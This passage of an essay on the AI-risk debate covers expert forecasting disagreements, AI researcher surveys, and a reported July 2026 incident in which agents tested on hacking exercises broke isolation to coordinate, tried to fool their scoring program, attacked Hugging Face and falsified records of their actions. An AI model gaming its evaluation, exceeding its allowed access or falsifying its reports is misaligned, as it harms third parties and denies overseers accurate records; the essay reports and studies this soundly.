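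Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the doubters distrusted such arguments as a guide to the future. A commenter on the institute's post sided with the doubters, partly because he had seen many arguments in academic philosophy with plausible premises convince hardly anyone but their authors. He thought that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good predictive records is probably not good enough to outweigh the general unreliability of long arguments about the future.

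This is a good reason for caution, but two things weaken it. First, the people with good predictive records were the ones who underestimated AI progress most. Second, another reader pointed out that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to offer a theory, since the historical record favours the other side. So the concerned group may have relied on theory because of the position they were defending, not because they generally like long arguments.

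### Surveys of AI researchers

The institute chose its 22 participants for their opposing views, so the study can't show how many experts hold each view. Large surveys are better for that. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods.

In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. But 48 percent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good outcomes. Many people who take a side on AI risk hold their view tentatively, as many do in philosophy.

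The answers also depended on the question. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave even odds that machines would do every task better than people by 2047, but gave even odds that machines could fully take over every occupation only by 2116. The two questions aren't identical, but a gap of 69 years is hard to justify, and it suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate.

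Between 2022 and 2023 the 2047 date moved 13 years closer and the date for occupations moved 48 years closer. Impressive new models had appeared in the meantime, including ChatGPT. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both years. Researchers therefore seem to have responded quickly to evidence about how soon powerful AI would arrive without becoming more worried about where it would lead. (Different people answered each time, so changes in who replied could explain part of the shift.)

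Opinion among people who work on AI risk seems to have been fairly steady too. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from that community who were about to attend a conference gave a median estimate of 25 percent, and a mean of 34 percent, for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The median concerned participant in 2023 also started at 25 percent. The two groups forecast different outcomes, and people who go to such conferences are not typical of AI researchers, so this is only weak evidence of stability.

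### Agents that broke out of their instructions

In July 2026, some events that people had only argued about took place. OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) on hacking exercises, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed.

A design mistake made some of the exercises impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They wanted to fool the program that scored them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

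Agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own exercise by running experiments to get information for the others. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7 percent of the records METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* pointed out with approval that at least one agent refused to take part.

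The evidence on the main events is strong, since the investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning as well as the messages. But two METR staff members and a researcher from another organisation had only six days at OpenAI, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong version criticised OpenAI for these terms and argued that neutral investigators should have the same kind of access and editorial independence as transport accident investigators.

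### What the incident settles

There is a fairly strong case that such evidence takes the debate out of philosophy. Carlsmith worried that AI systems might not plan consistently enough for his argument to work, but here hundreds of agents pursued a shared project for days. Thorstad objected that many known examples of training gone wrong came from very simple systems, but the July agents were far from simple, and many took a shortcut they knew was not allowed. People who still doubt that capable systems will seek access and influence as means to an ordinary goal now have to explain why these agents did.

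Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

The case against is that the agents were pursuing a small goal, a passing score on a test. Their behavior can be explained without supposing that they sought lasting control over people, and their activity wound down after many of their runs ended. The incident gives some support to the claim that intelligent agents are likely to pursue power, but it bears only indirectly on what Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit.

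Some of the missing steps can be investigated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks a full inquiry should answer, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, would look weaker if a modest change in training removed the behaviour for good, and stronger if the behaviour kept returning in new forms.

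The debate over AI risk still resembles philosophy in that nobody can safely test in advance what much more capable systems would do with a real chance of escaping control. People have to extrapolate, and those who distrust long theoretical arguments will do so differently from those who trust them.

People can also read the same incident as good news. Some of the concerned participants in 2023 said they would worry less if testers discovered dangerous abilities by 2030, because that would mean the tests had worked in time. That reading is harder here because the agents had already attacked another company, but OpenAI did let outsiders investigate within weeks.

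The incident does not clearly count as any of the events that the 2023 participants were asked to forecast. METR reported what agents did in one episode, not that models can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. The surveys also don't show how much the incident changed anyone's views, because AI Impacts sent out its latest one in December 2024 and the 59 people at the conference answered five months before the attack. Asking the institute's 22 participants the same questions again would show whether the doubters respond to a real demonstration as they said they would.
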